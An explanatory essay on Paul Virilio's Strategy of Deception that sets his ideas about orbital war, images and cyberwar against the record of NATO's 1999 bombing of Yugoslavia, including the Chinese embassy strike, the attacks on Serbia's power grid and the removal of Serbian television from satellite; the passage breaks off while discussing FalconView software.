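# Paul Virilio's Strategy of Deception: the Kosovo air war, information warfare and cyberwar

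## What is the book, and which war was it about?

*Strategy of Deception* is a short book about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in the spring of 1999. Paul Virilio, a French urbanist and critic of technology, finished it within months of the war. He argues that the humanitarian case for the bombing concealed a change in how powerful states fight. In his view, they were starting to direct war from orbit, feeding the public images of it, and learning to defeat a country by disabling the information systems it runs on.

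Virilio (1932–2018) was a boy in Nantes during the Second World War, when the German occupiers kept the population away from the coast. In Virilio and Armitage's *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, an interview that Armitage (2000), a British scholar of his work, circulated online in October of that year, Virilio recalled that he first saw the sea only after the war. He also found the German bunkers there, and concluded from them that an army had reorganised a whole continent as if it were one walled city. According to *Paul Virilio*, a profile by the European Graduate School, where he later taught, he worked on stained glass with Matisse, fought in the Algerian War and attended the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's lectures at the Sorbonne before he became an architect and a professor of architecture in Paris.

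The one idea a reader needs beforehand is dromology, Virilio's name for the study of speed and the power it gives. He made the word from the Greek *dromos*, a race or racetrack. He holds that movement, more than laws or contracts, decides who possesses a piece of land. Horsemen controlled the country they could ride across, and tanks and then planes extended that control. The last step is the signal that travels at the speed of light, which lets a commander see and act at a distance with no delay. Distance then stops protecting anyone, and Virilio says that "real time" has superseded "real space". He even says that the immense territories of the United States and Russia now amount to nothing. He also thought politics would suffer, because deliberation takes time. Frieze's obituary, *How Philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) Spoke to an Age of Acceleration*, recalls his word for the result,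 "dromocracy", the reign of speed in place of democracy.

Someone who thinks about war this way cares more about how fast each side can see and strike than about who holds which territory. The 1999 Kosovo war suited Virilio's approach very well.

### The air campaign

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which with Montenegro made up the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. About 84 per cent of its people were Albanian speakers and about 9 per cent were Serbs, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in *Causes et conséquences du conflit du Kosovo* (d'Arcimoles, 2000), a French naval officer's staff-college paper. Slobodan Milošević, then rising to power in Serbia, abolished the province's autonomy in 1989. The Albanian opposition, led by Ibrahim Rugova, was peaceful at first. From 1996 a guerrilla force, the Kosovo Liberation Army, fought for independence, and the Yugoslav army and police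 fought back hard. A ceasefire in October 1998 lasted about two months.

Reports emerged in January 1999 that 45 Albanians had been killed at the village of Račak, and NATO decided that only an armed peacekeeping force would separate the two sides. Yugoslavia refused to sign the Rambouillet accords, which would have brought 30,000 NATO peacekeepers into Kosovo and given NATO troops free passage through the country. NATO began bombing on 24 March without the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia and China could have used their vetoes.

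NATO's foreign ministers set out their aims on 12 April. They wanted an end to the violence and repression, the withdrawal of Yugoslav soldiers, police and paramilitaries from Kosovo, an international peacekeeping presence, the safe return of all refugees, and a political settlement along the lines of Rambouillet. All these aims concerned the ground in Kosovo, but NATO pursued them almost entirely from the air. About a thousand aircraft, controlled from an operations centre at Vicenza in Italy, flew more than 38,000 sorties, of which just over 10,000 were strikes. NATO hit military targets first, and later also bridges, factories, power stations and the state broadcaster.

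The obvious alternative to bombing was an invasion, but the allies would not agree to one. France and Germany opposed it vigorously from April on, and French estimates put the army it would need at 500,000. The US government concluded that a land operation had no support and recommitted itself to bombing. Inside Kosovo, Serbian forces responded to the first strikes by burning villages, and over the whole war Yugoslav forces drove out some 848,000 people. The bombing killed about 1,000 members of the Yugoslav security forces and between 489 and 528 civilians. NATO lost two soldiers, both on a training mission. Many people besides Virilio were struck by how lopsided the war was. *Virtual war*, a 2000 essay in Prospect, compares the war as citizens of NATO countries experienced it to a football game, because they were spectators with nothing essential of their own at stake.

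Milošević gave in on 3 June, the bombing stopped on 10 June, and a NATO-led force entered Kosovo, which came under UN administration. Why he gave in is still disputed. The military historian John Keegan took the outcome as proof that air power alone can win a war. The British general Mike Jackson gave most weight to Russia's decision on 3 June to urge Belgrade to surrender. Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded the campaign, was convinced that preparations for a ground attack had moved Milošević, though it is hard to see why Milošević would have feared an invasion that the allies plainly did not want. The dispute matters for Virilio's book because he treats Kosovo as a war that bypassed territory. If Clark was right, the prospect of soldiers crossing a border helped to end it. Territory also mattered to the people living there. More than 164,000 Serbs and 24,000 Roma left Kosovo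 in the days after the Yugoslav army withdrew.

### The doctrine

American planners already had an explanation for why a war might go like this. Through the 1990s they spoke of a Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA), meaning that sensors, networks and precision weapons were transforming war. A satellite, drone or radar finds a target, a network passes its position to someone who can order a strike, and a guided weapon hits it, ideally before it has moved. The parts already existed, but the planners expected that joining them would be revolutionary, because a force that completes these steps faster than its enemy should need fewer soldiers and bombs to do the same damage.

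The related aim of information dominance is to know far more about the battlefield than the enemy does and to deny the enemy that knowledge. Denying the enemy knowledge makes radars, telephone exchanges, transmitters and their electricity supply top-priority targets, and much of what Virilio says about cyberwar is based on this part of the aim.

Virilio read the Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA) as a military doctrine about time. In his interview with Armitage, he said that it "begins with the application of the speed of light". He described Kosovo as a test site for the RMA and said the war had advanced two Pentagon ambitions, "Global Information Dominance" and "Global Air Power". He cited no Pentagon document for either, so the phrases are better evidence of how he understood American strategy than of the strategy itself.

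Virilio and the planners he attacked agreed that electronics had created a new kind of war, but disagreed about whether to welcome it. Geyer (1998), a German-born historian, had noticed this odd agreement the year before the Kosovo war. In *Elektronische Todesarten*, he observed that the idea of a historical break had once belonged to esoteric French theorists of the postmodern and their academic followers in America, but that everyone who thought about war now took it for granted. He called information warfare a utopia of the coming century.

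### The book and its title

The Paris house Galilée published *Stratégie de la déception* in September 1999, according to a bookseller's record, Biblio's *Stratégie de la déception*. That date may be a few weeks too early. Letizia Paolozzi (1999), who interviewed Virilio for the Italian daily *L'Unità* on 24 October, introduced the book as about to appear, and the interview must have been recent, since she asked him about that month's award of the Nobel Peace Prize to Médecins sans Frontières. Either way, Virilio wrote the book quickly, when the refugees had barely returned home. Verso published Chris Turner's English translation in 2000, though Schweitzer Online's *Strategy of Deception* dates the 88-page paperback to January 2001.

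The current e-book has 82 pages, according to Perlego's *Strategy of Deception*, with four numbered but untitled chapters, an author's note, a translator's note and endnotes. Verso, the publisher, describes it in *Strategy of Deception* as a "trenchant denunciation" that "unites theory with a riveting study of the conflict". The first half of that description seems fair, but the book does not recount the campaign sortie by sortie. The European Graduate School quotes a sentence from page 57 that gives a fair idea of the style. Unable to abolish the bomb, Virilio writes, "we have decided, then, to abolish the state", and in the same sentence he brings in the military-industrial complex, the information bomb and a future "genetic bomb" that will alter the human race.

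The book is a collection of essays, according to the same profile, but the publishers' and booksellers' records list no earlier publication for any of its four chapters. In a note at the front of his previous book, *La bombe informatique*, Virilio (1998) wrote that some of its chapters had appeared between 1996 and 1998 in the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, the *Tages-Anzeiger* of Zurich and *Der Standard* of Vienna. The Kosovo chapters may well have also first appeared in German-language newspapers, during the bombing, but that is a guess from precedent.

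The French title contains a pun that is lost in English. In everyday French, *déception* means disappointment, and a French writer who meant deceit would ordinarily choose another word. Paolozzi explained to her Italian readers that Virilio was using it in both a Latin sense, *disinganno* (disenchantment, or the loss of an illusion), and an English sense, disinformation. Both senses fit his argument that the war was a campaign of deceit and also a disappointment, above all for Europeans, whose institutions he thought had failed in it.

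Virilio had been thinking about the English sense for some time. The first chapter of his *War and Cinema* (1984) takes its title from the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu's idea that military force rests on deception. In his interview with Armitage, Virilio listed the people such strategies are meant to fool: the Serbs or the Iraqis, anyone who might support Milošević or Saddam Hussein, and the general public at home, through radio and television. He had also written about strategy in the sense of disappointment. The archive of Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, holds his 1995 essay "Strategien der Enttäuschung" (strategies of disappointment), so he had something very like the phrase four years before the war to which he attached it. Translators of the book chose deceit over disappointment. The German edition of 2000 is *Die Strategie der Täuschung*, and the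 Chinese title of 2004 also means a strategy of deceiving.

### The quarrel in France

Virilio believed that the French press had shut him out. Paolozzi had remarked to him that, leaving aside one notorious travel report, he and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu seemed to have been alone in opposing the intervention. Virilio replied that several newspapers had interviewed him when the war was ten days old, but his views did not go in the direction they wanted, and so "at 68" (he was 67) he found himself censored in France for the first time in his life. Only the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* would publish him.

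They were not alone, and Régis Debray, who wrote the travel report, had much more to say than she allowed. *Dann kann er was erzählen* (Schmid, 1999), an article in the Berlin weekly *Jungle World*, followed the affair at the time. Debray had been with Che Guevara in Bolivia in the 1960s and had advised President Mitterrand in the 1980s. On 1 April, two days before Virilio's ten days were up, *Le Monde* ran his essay against the bombing. Debray accused the war's supporters of having adopted an American way of seeing. He wrote that thought becomes American when it replaces time with space, history with technology and politics with the gospel. He argued that such thinking was bound to fail in the Balkans, where nobody could settle anything without a careful knowledge of very old conflicts.

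The philosopher Alain Finkielkraut, who had been pressing for military action against Serbia since 1993, replied in the same newspaper. He said Debray was so busy fitting reality into an ideology that he had lost sight of reality. He also criticized people who interpreted the present through the past and saw German great-power politics at work again.

Debray took the charge of unreality seriously and spent nine days in Serbia, four of them in Kosovo. He published his impressions in the weekly *Marianne*, where he remarked that one could still eat with Albanians in an Albanian pizzeria in Pristina. In an open letter to President Chirac, again in *Le Monde*, he asked whether NATO was making war on a whole people while it talked of fighting a dictator. He rejected the comparison of Milošević with Hitler and proposed a comparison with French rule in Algeria, where the army had forced a million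 civilians into camps. The response was ferocious. Bernard-Henri Lévy likened him to the fascist writer Drieu La Rochelle. The social scientist Alain Joxe accused him of refusing to choose democracy over fascism and of making light of ethnic cleansing. Schmid thought the report clumsy and in places provokingly naive, since Debray praised the free talk on café terraces and left out the censorship of the media. He also thought that the word "collaborator" had little to do with what Debray had written, and that Joxe had reversed the meaning of a piece of French self-criticism.

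Others on the left supported neither side. Daniel Bensaid (1999), a Trotskyist philosopher, took the position "neither Milosevic nor NATO" that April, calling for an end to the bombing and self-determination for Kosovo. He complained that anyone who refused to pick a side could expect to be called a *munichois*, an appeaser in the tradition of Munich. There were doubts even at the French forces' staff college, where d'Arcimoles concluded over the following winter that the war had been largely provoked and that its real objectives differed from the stated ones.

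Given this evidence, Virilio's complaint looks overstated. Individual editors may have dropped his interviews, and he was in a position to know. But *Le Monde* gave one opponent of the war space at least twice, and *Marianne* also gave him space, so the French press was willing to print opposition to the war. Virilio was also well connected to that press. Armitage notes in *The Theorist of Speed* that periodicals such as *Le Monde diplomatique* regularly sought his opinion. His appearance in a Frankfurt newspaper is weak evidence that the French press had shut him out, because he had been writing for German-language papers for years. Opponents of the war did face abuse in France, and Debray got most of it.

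Virilio and Debray were closer than their vocabularies suggest, since both thought that technology had taken over where historical judgement belonged. Debray complained that space had driven out time, by which he meant the long time of history. Virilio made the reverse complaint, but he was referring to the instant time of the live broadcast. Virilio was not a pacifist about Kosovo. When Paolozzi told him that the columns of refugees had been unbearable to watch and that something had to be done, he did not deny it. He answered that television had worked on the public as American television preachers do, through emotion and without analysis. He also called this particular intervention wholly counterproductive, because Milošević was still in power and the ethnic cleansing was now happening in the opposite direction.

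## Why did Virilio say the war was fought from orbit?

Virilio's claim about orbit grew out of his older idea that whoever can move through a territory controls it. By 1999 he thought that an army could control a country without entering it, by using satellites and aircraft to find and strike anything there from above. In his interview with Armitage, he said that sovereignty now lies in controlling a territory and no longer in the territory itself. Because that control includes knowing exactly where things are, he called the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American network of navigation satellites, "a form of sovereignty", and he was not surprised that the European Union wanted a network of its own.

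Virilio says NATO directed the war from "orbital space", his name for the zone of satellites and signals. According to Verso's summary of the book, orbital space is replacing territorial space, and global surveillance now works together with bombers and missiles.

### A roof without walls

Virilio explained the change to Armitage with a remark by Arthur Harris, who ran Britain's bombing of Germany and used to say that Hitler's "Fortress Europe" had no roof. The Germans had walls, including the Atlantic bunkers that Virilio explored after the war, but the Allies had air supremacy and attacked from above. Virilio said Kosovo was a fortress with a roof but no walls. NATO controlled the sky but had hardly any soldiers on the ground. There was no real siege and practically no blockade, and he recalled that France and Germany had opposed closing the Adriatic without a UN mandate.

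The comparison is memorable but inexact. The roof that Harris found missing would have protected the people inside the fortress, whereas NATO used its roof to bomb from. The missing walls were also partly a diplomatic choice. According to Thomas (2000), in *Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority*, an article in the US Army War College's quarterly, Clark told a Senate committee after the war that there had been lawful ways to close the Danube and the Adriatic ports.

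### Finding a target by satellite

"Orbital" is a loose word for the war, since NATO's bombs fell from aircraft, but the campaign relied heavily on satellites. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study that the US Air Force commissioned from the research institute RAND, counts more than 50 American and European satellites that supported it. They photographed targets, monitored the weather, relayed messages and guided bombs. The US Army's Hunter drones sent video by satellite to the United States and from there to the operations centre at Vicenza, with a delay of one second. This clearly illustrates what Virilio meant by real time superseding real space.

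GPS depends on timing. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances fix a point on the earth. A fourth lets the receiver correct its clock, which matters because an error of a millionth of a second would put the distance off by 300 metres. Virilio's remark that the RMA begins with the speed of light is almost literally true of this technology.

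The weapon that depended on it most was the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that steers it to a set of coordinates. In Kosovo only the B-2 stealth bomber dropped it. Lambeth describes B-2 crews taking off from Missouri, flying for about 15 hours, releasing up to 16 bombs from 40,000 feet, usually through cloud, and flying home. On the way in, the aircraft's radar took two images of the target to correct the coordinates, which reduced the average miss to less than half the 13 metres specified for the bomb alone. The B-2 flew under half a per cent of the strike sorties but dropped 11 per cent of the bombs aimed at fixed targets. Those flights best support Virilio's picture of the war, and he mentioned them himself.

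He also mentioned a limit of satellite positioning. He said French commanders had told their troops that they would enter Kosovo in half-tracks across open fields, and had forgotten about the landmines. A GPS receiver gives a soldier's position but can't detect buried mines.

### Vision without looking

Virilio's other favourite weapon was the cruise missile, his standard example of a vision machine, a device that senses and interprets its surroundings without a human looking. The missile flies low, and its radar measures the rise and fall of the ground below. An onboard computer compares this profile with a stored map and corrects the course. The missile needs finer detail close to the target, so a camera photographs the scene and the computer matches the picture with a stored image. Virilio described such missiles as flying cameras whose results a computer interprets, and called the process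 "sightless vision". He told Armitage that Kosovo had totally confirmed *The Vision Machine*, his 1988 book on the subject.

Total confirmation is too strong. The American and British navies fired 218 Tomahawk cruise missiles, while American aircraft alone dropped more than 23,000 bombs and missiles. The JDAM has no camera or radar and flies to its coordinates regardless of what is there. A laser-guided bomb homes in on a spot of laser light that somebody has to keep on the target. Most of the precision in Kosovo therefore came from weapons with no vision or from people looking through a sight.

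The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows what can go wrong with a weapon guided only by coordinates. On 7 May a B-2 dropped JDAMs on the building, and they landed exactly where the crew had aimed them. Lambeth reports three bombs and four deaths, though the more usual figures are five bombs and three deaths. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement. Clark was pressing his planners for 2,000 targets at the time, and the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, which had no particular knowledge of Yugoslavia or of targeting, proposed the agency as the CIA's first nomination of the war. The division had the right street address, but when its staff looked for it on overhead images, they picked the wrong building, a block away on the same street. Their 1992 map had been updated in 1997 but still did not show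 the embassy, which had moved there in 1996.

A mid-level CIA analyst familiar with the arms agency had doubts and raised questions, but nobody resolved them. Staff at the American military headquarters for Europe also had doubts, which never reached their superiors. In the Gulf War, when planners were unsure of an embassy's location, they had officials ask the government concerned. The embassy bombing caused a crisis with Beijing, disrupted the negotiations to end the war, and stopped the bombing of Belgrade for two weeks. NATO then announced an "iron-clad requirement" that people with first-hand knowledge review each target. On the first day after the bombing of the capital resumed, NATO aircraft damaged the residences of the Swedish, Spanish and Norwegian ambassadors.

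Many people concluded that the Americans had hit the embassy on purpose, partly because the bombs landed on the section that housed the defence attaché and the intelligence staff. Lambeth disagrees, arguing that Washington could not have kept such a plot secret and that the diplomatic damage was predictably far greater than any military gain.

Virilio mentioned the embassy only as an example of GPS bombing, adding "or at least that is what we were told". The attack is better evidence for his argument than he noticed, since it shows that a crew can cross an ocean and destroy a building that no one along the way has looked at properly. But it does not support his further complaint that software now decides the fate of wars, as a Caesar or a Napoleon once did, because officials chose the building and other officials failed to stop them. People also set most of the limits on the air campaign.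 Nineteen governments had to agree on how to run the war. To spare civilians, NATO bombed bridges only on weeknights between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., which its air commander, Michael Short, said made its planes easier to shoot at.

### Images as supplies

Since *War and Cinema* Virilio had argued that an army needs images just as it needs oil and ammunition. He called the supply of images the "logistics of perception". The same pictures can serve two purposes, as when a drone's video helps a pilot find a tank and the film of the tank exploding goes out on the evening news. He told Armitage that high-ranking French officers had once asked how he could have described this in 1984, years before the Gulf War. He replied that the problem was theirs, because they had not been doing their job.

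He thought this supply of images deceived the public at home as well as the enemy, though he did not accuse NATO of faking any. He objected, as he had to Paolozzi, that the coverage worked on viewers' emotions, and he said the "humanitarian" faces hid the reality of the war. *Mapping European security after Kosovo* (van Ham and Medvedev, 2002) describes the war in very similar terms, as a virtual war that largely bypassed territory. Medvedev, in his own chapter, goes further than Virilio and argues that once smart weapons carried cameras, their purpose changed from destruction to entertainment. This seems overstated, since the weapons went on destroying things.

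Virilio was right that the public depended on what NATO chose to release. Cabinet (2000) notes that, apart from the satellite pictures shown at NATO and Pentagon briefings, the best images anyone could buy came from the French SPOT satellites and had a resolution of ten metres. A tank is smaller than that, so outsiders could not use them to check how many tanks NATO had hit.

The images did not flow as smoothly as Virilio supposed. Verso's summary of his book describes governments, the military and the media merging into one "seamless" process. Thomas notes that many of the cockpit films of successful strikes appeared on television, but Lambeth found that the analysts in England who assessed the damage did not use such films. As a result, NATO repeatedly sent aircraft back to targets that its pilots knew they had already hit.

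Virilio also wrote about deception as something NATO did, but the Serbs were very good at it, and his own theory should have made him interested in their methods. They knew roughly when satellites and reconnaissance flights would pass, so they left real vehicles in view and later swapped them for dummies. From 15,000 feet, an old tractor with a telephone pole attached could pass for a tank. Milošević also controlled what his own people saw. NATO's broadcasting plane could not safely go near Belgrade, and according to one report that Thomas cites, the alliance offered to suspend the bombing in return for three hours of Serbian airtime each evening.

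### Baudrillard and the soldiers who stayed in barracks

Virilio's emphasis on images might suggest that he agreed with Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist who argued that the Gulf War did not take place. Baudrillard made the argument in three newspaper essays between January and March 1991. He accepted that people had died, but doubted that such one-sided killing deserved to be called a war. He also thought that viewers who knew it only through managed pictures could no longer tell the event from its presentation.

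Armitage asked Virilio whether one could say the same of Kosovo. Virilio said that Baudrillard was a friend but that he disagreed with him. He saw the Gulf War as a world war in miniature, with the power of a global conflict concentrated on a small area. He said the Kosovo war also took place, but in orbital space, and compared it to the birth of a new kind of navy. Armitage (2000) traces the disagreement to Virilio's hostility to semiotics and Nietzschean nihilism, and adds that Virilio thought the narrative of justice could not be deconstructed. Baudrillard treated the image as a substitute for the event, whereas Virilio treated it as part of how the war was fought, which has the advantage of explaining the casualties.

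Virilio thought the war had immobilised people, a condition he called "polar inertia", and he applied the term to soldiers as well as television audiences. In his account, troops stayed in barracks and watched the battle, and the army occupied the ground only once the war was over. Task Force Hawk fits this description closely. Clark asked for Apache attack helicopters to hunt Serbian armour, and the US Army sent 24, along with tanks, howitzers and 5,350 soldiers, which took more than 500 transport flights. By the end of May the deployment had cost $254 million. The Apaches never flew a combat mission, because commanders thought the remaining Serbian air defences were too dangerous. The two soldiers NATO lost in the war were the crew of an Apache that crashed in training.

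Virilio added that war at a distance is "terribly weak in the face of terrorism", because a person who plants a bomb can walk away. He pointed to the boys of the Palestinian intifada, who could harass one of the best armies in the world because they were free to move. Kosovo also offers an example. Lambeth describes how Serbian units there hid their tanks and sent a few men in a single vehicle to terrorise a village, and NATO could do very little to stop them.

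### What the sensors missed

Guided weapons made up a smaller share of the bombing than Virilio's account suggests. American aircraft used 23,315 bombs and missiles, of which 6,728, or 29 per cent, were precision-guided, up from less than 10 per cent in the Gulf War. Twenty-one heavy bombers delivered nearly half of the total. Ten of them were B-52s, a type that first flew in 1952.

The weather was a constant problem because clouds block lasers. *The Balkan Air War*, a history in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the JDAM was often the only weapon crews could use, and that stocks fell so low that an American general called it "really touch and go" whether they would last until the next delivery. According to Thomas, pilots who could not find or properly attack their targets dropped millions of dollars' worth of bombs into the Adriatic and open country, because they could not land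 with them on board.

The Yugoslav army made things harder still by refusing to fight. Ribnikar (2003), in *Les leçons de la campagne du Kosovo*, explains that it had learned this from studying the Gulf War. An air defence battery reveals its position when it switches on its radar, and once the batteries are destroyed, enemy planes can fly low and attack the troops. So the Yugoslavs mostly left their radars off. NATO could not find the batteries to destroy them, and it kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet, where it is difficult to tell a tank from a decoy. The army had also scattered 8,000 tonnes of ammunition over 142 localities. By staying hidden, it kept a good deal of its sovereignty, if sovereignty belongs to whoever can locate things.

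Estimates of the damage fell steadily after the war, as the figures that Thomas and Ribnikar collected show.

| Estimate | Tanks | Other armoured vehicles | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Clark, July 1999 | 110 | 210 | 449 |
| Clark, revised | 93 | 153 | not given |
| Wrecks found by a NATO team, reported September 1999 | 26, including similar-looking guns | not given | not given |
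| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The low figures are open to dispute. Thomas points out that the NATO team did not visit Serbia, where there may have been more wrecks. Clark said that the Yugoslavs had removed their wrecks, which Ribnikar considers technically impossible. Even so, the first claims were almost certainly much too high.

Thomas concludes that NATO had nearly total information superiority (the Pentagon's term for much the same thing as information dominance) but often misread what it had collected. He thought that automated warfare was "still a long way off". He was writing in an army journal, and the army had reason to favor that view after a war that NATO had fought without ground troops. But Lambeth, writing for the air force, also calls the effort against Serbian troops in the field largely a failure. James Ellis, the American admiral who headed NATO's southern command,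 warned that the flood of information lengthened the time commanders took to decide. This weakens Virilio's assumption that faster signals meant faster war.

### Why Milošević gave in

The missing tanks probably made little difference to the outcome. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001), another RAND study for the US Air Force, finds that Serbian officials hardly mentioned military losses when they explained the decision to settle. By Hosmer's account, the main reason was fear of what would follow a refusal. On 2 June the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, and the Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, brought NATO's terms to Belgrade. Milošević and his colleagues took them as an ultimatum with Russian backing, and expected NATO to destroy the remaining bridges, power stations, telephone systems and factories if they refused.

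Hosmer relies heavily on what Milošević and his associates said, and a defeated leader has good reason to say that he faced overwhelming force. The explanation is still plausible, because by June NATO had been hitting such targets for weeks and Serbia had no way to protect them. They were also easy to find, since a power station does not move and planners can look up its position in advance. The orbital war that Virilio described therefore worked best against fixed targets.

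The threat of invasion is harder to dismiss than NATO's public statements suggest. Thomas cites a *Washington Post* report that defence ministers met secretly at the end of May to plan an invasion. Lambeth objects that it would have taken months to prepare, while the bombs were falling every day. Yet he concedes in a footnote that only a credible report of NATO's intention to invade persuaded Moscow to help. If that is right, the prospect of a ground war changed Russia's position, and losing Russia's support helped persuade Milošević to yield. It then makes little sense to ask whether bombing, the threat of invasion or diplomacy alone made him yield, and territory was part of the explanation.

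Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* gives a stranger account, in which Milošević gave in as part of a plan with Russia to keep north-eastern Kosovo for Serbia. Russian troops did reach Pristina, and Moscow meant to fly in more. The evidence for a joint plan looks circumstantial, but the way it failed is relevant to Virilio's thesis. Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania refused to let the Russian transports through their airspace, and Moscow would not risk having them forced down. This left the soldiers at Pristina stranded.

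## What did he mean by cyberwar and a second deterrence?

Fear of losing Serbia's remaining power stations and telephone systems helped persuade Milošević to settle. Virilio cared about attacks on such systems because he believed the United States was learning from them how to make a new kind of threat, which would replace the threat of nuclear attack.

### From the atomic bomb to the accident

The idea goes back to *La bombe informatique*, which Virilio published the year before the war. A review in New Left Review quotes its comparison of the atomic bomb, which uses radioactivity to smash matter, with the "information bomb", which uses "the interactivity of information to shatter peace". By "information bomb" Virilio meant the destructive potential of networked information systems, chiefly the internet, but he stretched the term to cover mobile phones, zero-hours contracts, data banks and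 the mapping of the human genome.

Virilio set out the rest of the argument in his interview with Armitage. An atomic bomb causes what he called a specific accident, which destroys one city and leaves the next one standing. A failure in a network can spread. When a power line trips, its load shifts to other lines, which may overload and trip in turn, cutting off the pumps, telephone exchanges and banks that need the current. Virilio called a failure that spreads until people feel it everywhere the "integral accident". He called the power to threaten other countries with such an accident the "second deterrence", and said it was already superseding nuclear deterrence. He thought the United States wanted to return to its position just after Hiroshima, when no other country had the bomb.

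The Prussian general Clausewitz had called war the continuation of politics by other means. Virilio expected the integral accident to replace war in that sentence "in the very near future". A government would get its way by causing or threatening a breakdown, without needing to invade. Virilio called even a deliberate breakdown an accident because he had long held that every technology brings its own kind of failure with it, as the ship brought the shipwreck, so an attacker only triggers a failure that the network's builders had already made possible.

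He also said that interactivity is the equivalent of radioactivity, because it causes "a kind of disintegration". Interactivity here means that connected systems respond to one another at once, which lets trouble in one spread to the others. A chain reaction would be a closer parallel, because a uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split neighbouring nuclei, whereas a radioactive atom decays regardless of the atoms around it.

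Virilio changed what he meant by deterrence between the two books. According to New Left Review, the information bomb required a new deterrence to keep societies from disintegrating, so deterrence meant protection against the bomb. After Kosovo, he used the word to mean that the bomb's owner deters everyone else.

### The Asian financial crisis

Virilio compared the integral accident to systemic risk, the danger that one financial institution's failure will bring down others. If a bank's borrowers do not repay it, the bank may be unable to repay its own creditors, and worried depositors may then withdraw their money from sound banks. This comparison works much better than the one with radioactivity. Banks lend to each other and power companies link their grids to cover shortages, but these links also spread failures.

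Virilio's example is a poor one. He told Armitage that automated trading programmes had sparked the Asian financial crisis, which he dated to 1998. The crisis began in July 1997, when Thailand ran short of foreign reserves and stopped defending the baht's peg to the dollar. Banks and companies in Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea had borrowed heavily in dollars, often for less than a year, and invested the money in property and factories that would take much longer to pay off. When the local currencies fell, the debts took more local money to repay. Foreign lenders refused to renew their loans, and the scramble for dollars pushed the currencies down further.

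Economists disagree about how much weak banks and panicking lenders each contributed to the crisis, but neither explanation requires a trading programme to have started it. The crisis also took about four months to spread from Bangkok to Seoul, whereas Virilio's accident is supposed to travel at the speed of light. The American stock market crash of October 1987 would have been a better example for Virilio, because computer programmes that sold automatically as prices fell made it worse.

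### Switching off the power

The Kosovo war gave Virilio a stronger example. American F-117 stealth aircraft dropped "graphite bombs" on five transformer yards in Serbia in the early hours of 3 May. The bombs released small canisters of treated fibre, which unwound in the air and settled over the high-voltage equipment. Power lines are mostly bare metal, and only the air between them keeps the current from jumping across. A conducting fibre bridges that gap and causes a short circuit, and safety switches then cut the power. Engineers have to clear all the fibre before restoring power, because any they miss will cause another short.

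The Los Angeles Times' *Despite Russian’s Visit, Clinton Firm on Kosovo* reported that Serbia lost 70 per cent of its electrical service and described the fibres as carbon. The Serbian study *NATO attack on FR Yugoslavia in 1999* examined them under an electron microscope and found mostly silica coated with aluminium, so the graphite bomb may have contained little graphite. About 500 workers cleared enough fibres to restart the equipment within 15 hours, and they needed only four hours after a second attack on 8 May.

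The choice of weapon was a diplomatic compromise. President Chirac opposed hitting Belgrade's grid with high explosives, so American planners worked with French officers to find something he would accept. American cruise missiles had already scattered similar fibres over Baghdad's power network in 1991.

Still, NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, described the result much as Virilio might have, saying that NATO now had "its finger on the light switch" and could turn the power off whenever it wanted. That is a threat to disable a country repeatedly. In the book, on a page that the European Graduate School quotes, Virilio writes of an attacker who seeks to eliminate "only life", meaning the opponent's "energetic vitality", and a blackout fits the phrase well.

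But the light switch was not enough for NATO, and on three consecutive nights from 24 May it attacked the grid with far more destructive force. The attacks cut power to 80 per cent of Serbia, left millions of people without electricity or water, and disrupted the computers that ran the banks. The damage did spread through connected systems, as Virilio said it would, but the disaster was national and took heavy bombing to produce.

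Pentagon lawyers had already considered such indirect effects in *An Assessment of International Legal Issues in Information Operations* (1999). They recalled that Iraq had called the 1991 attack on Baghdad's electricity attempted genocide, arguing that the sewage pumps had stopped and an epidemic might follow. The lawyers dismissed the accusation but concluded that a commander must make a reasonable effort to find out whether public health depends on a system before attacking it.

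### Taking Serbian television off the satellite

Virilio's next example was the loss of a television signal. For two months NATO had been bombing the studios, antennas and relay stations of Serbian state television while a European satellite kept broadcasting the same programmes. According to Pearlstein (1999), in *Serb TV Gets Notice It's Canceled*, viewers with dishes in Yugoslavia, Bosnia, Bulgaria and Hungary could watch them, and Serbia could use the satellite feed to get back on air after bombs knocked out a relay station. One NATO ambassador called this "quite embarrassing".

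Eutelsat, the consortium that owned the satellite, voted on 20 May to drop the channel. Thirty-one members voted in favour, Russia, Belarus and Armenia voted against, and Greece (an EU member), Ukraine and the Vatican abstained. Virilio was wrong to say that the European Union cut off the service, since Eutelsat had many more member countries than the EU. His claim that this went against the explicit wishes of the UN looks doubtful. Pearlstein attributes the vote to heavy diplomatic pressure from NATO and mentions no UN objection, and Virilio gave Armitage no source for one.

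Defenders of press freedom opposed the suspension. In *Rebroadcasts of Serbian state television suspended* (1999), Reporters sans frontières condemned it as an attack on the free circulation of information, while agreeing that the station had become a propaganda tool of the regime. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, asked for examples of the incitement to genocide and racial hatred that the British government had given as a reason, but neither the government department nor Eutelsat could supply further details. ARTICLE 19 accepted incitement as grounds for action against a broadcaster, but not mere political propaganda. The Pentagon's lawyers combined the two, describing the programmes as "hostile to the NATO mission" and as a material contribution to Serbian human rights violations.

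Virilio makes mistakes about who silenced the transmitter, but the case still fits his argument. Thirty-one governments used a vote to silence a transmitter that no bomber could reach.

### FalconView and automated war

Virilio also thought machines were taking over the conduct of war. He told Armitage that Bill Gates had published a book in 1999 detailing how Microsoft's "Falconview" software would enable the destruction of bridges in Kosovo. He used this to support his complaint that software had replaced commanders like Caesar or Napoleon.

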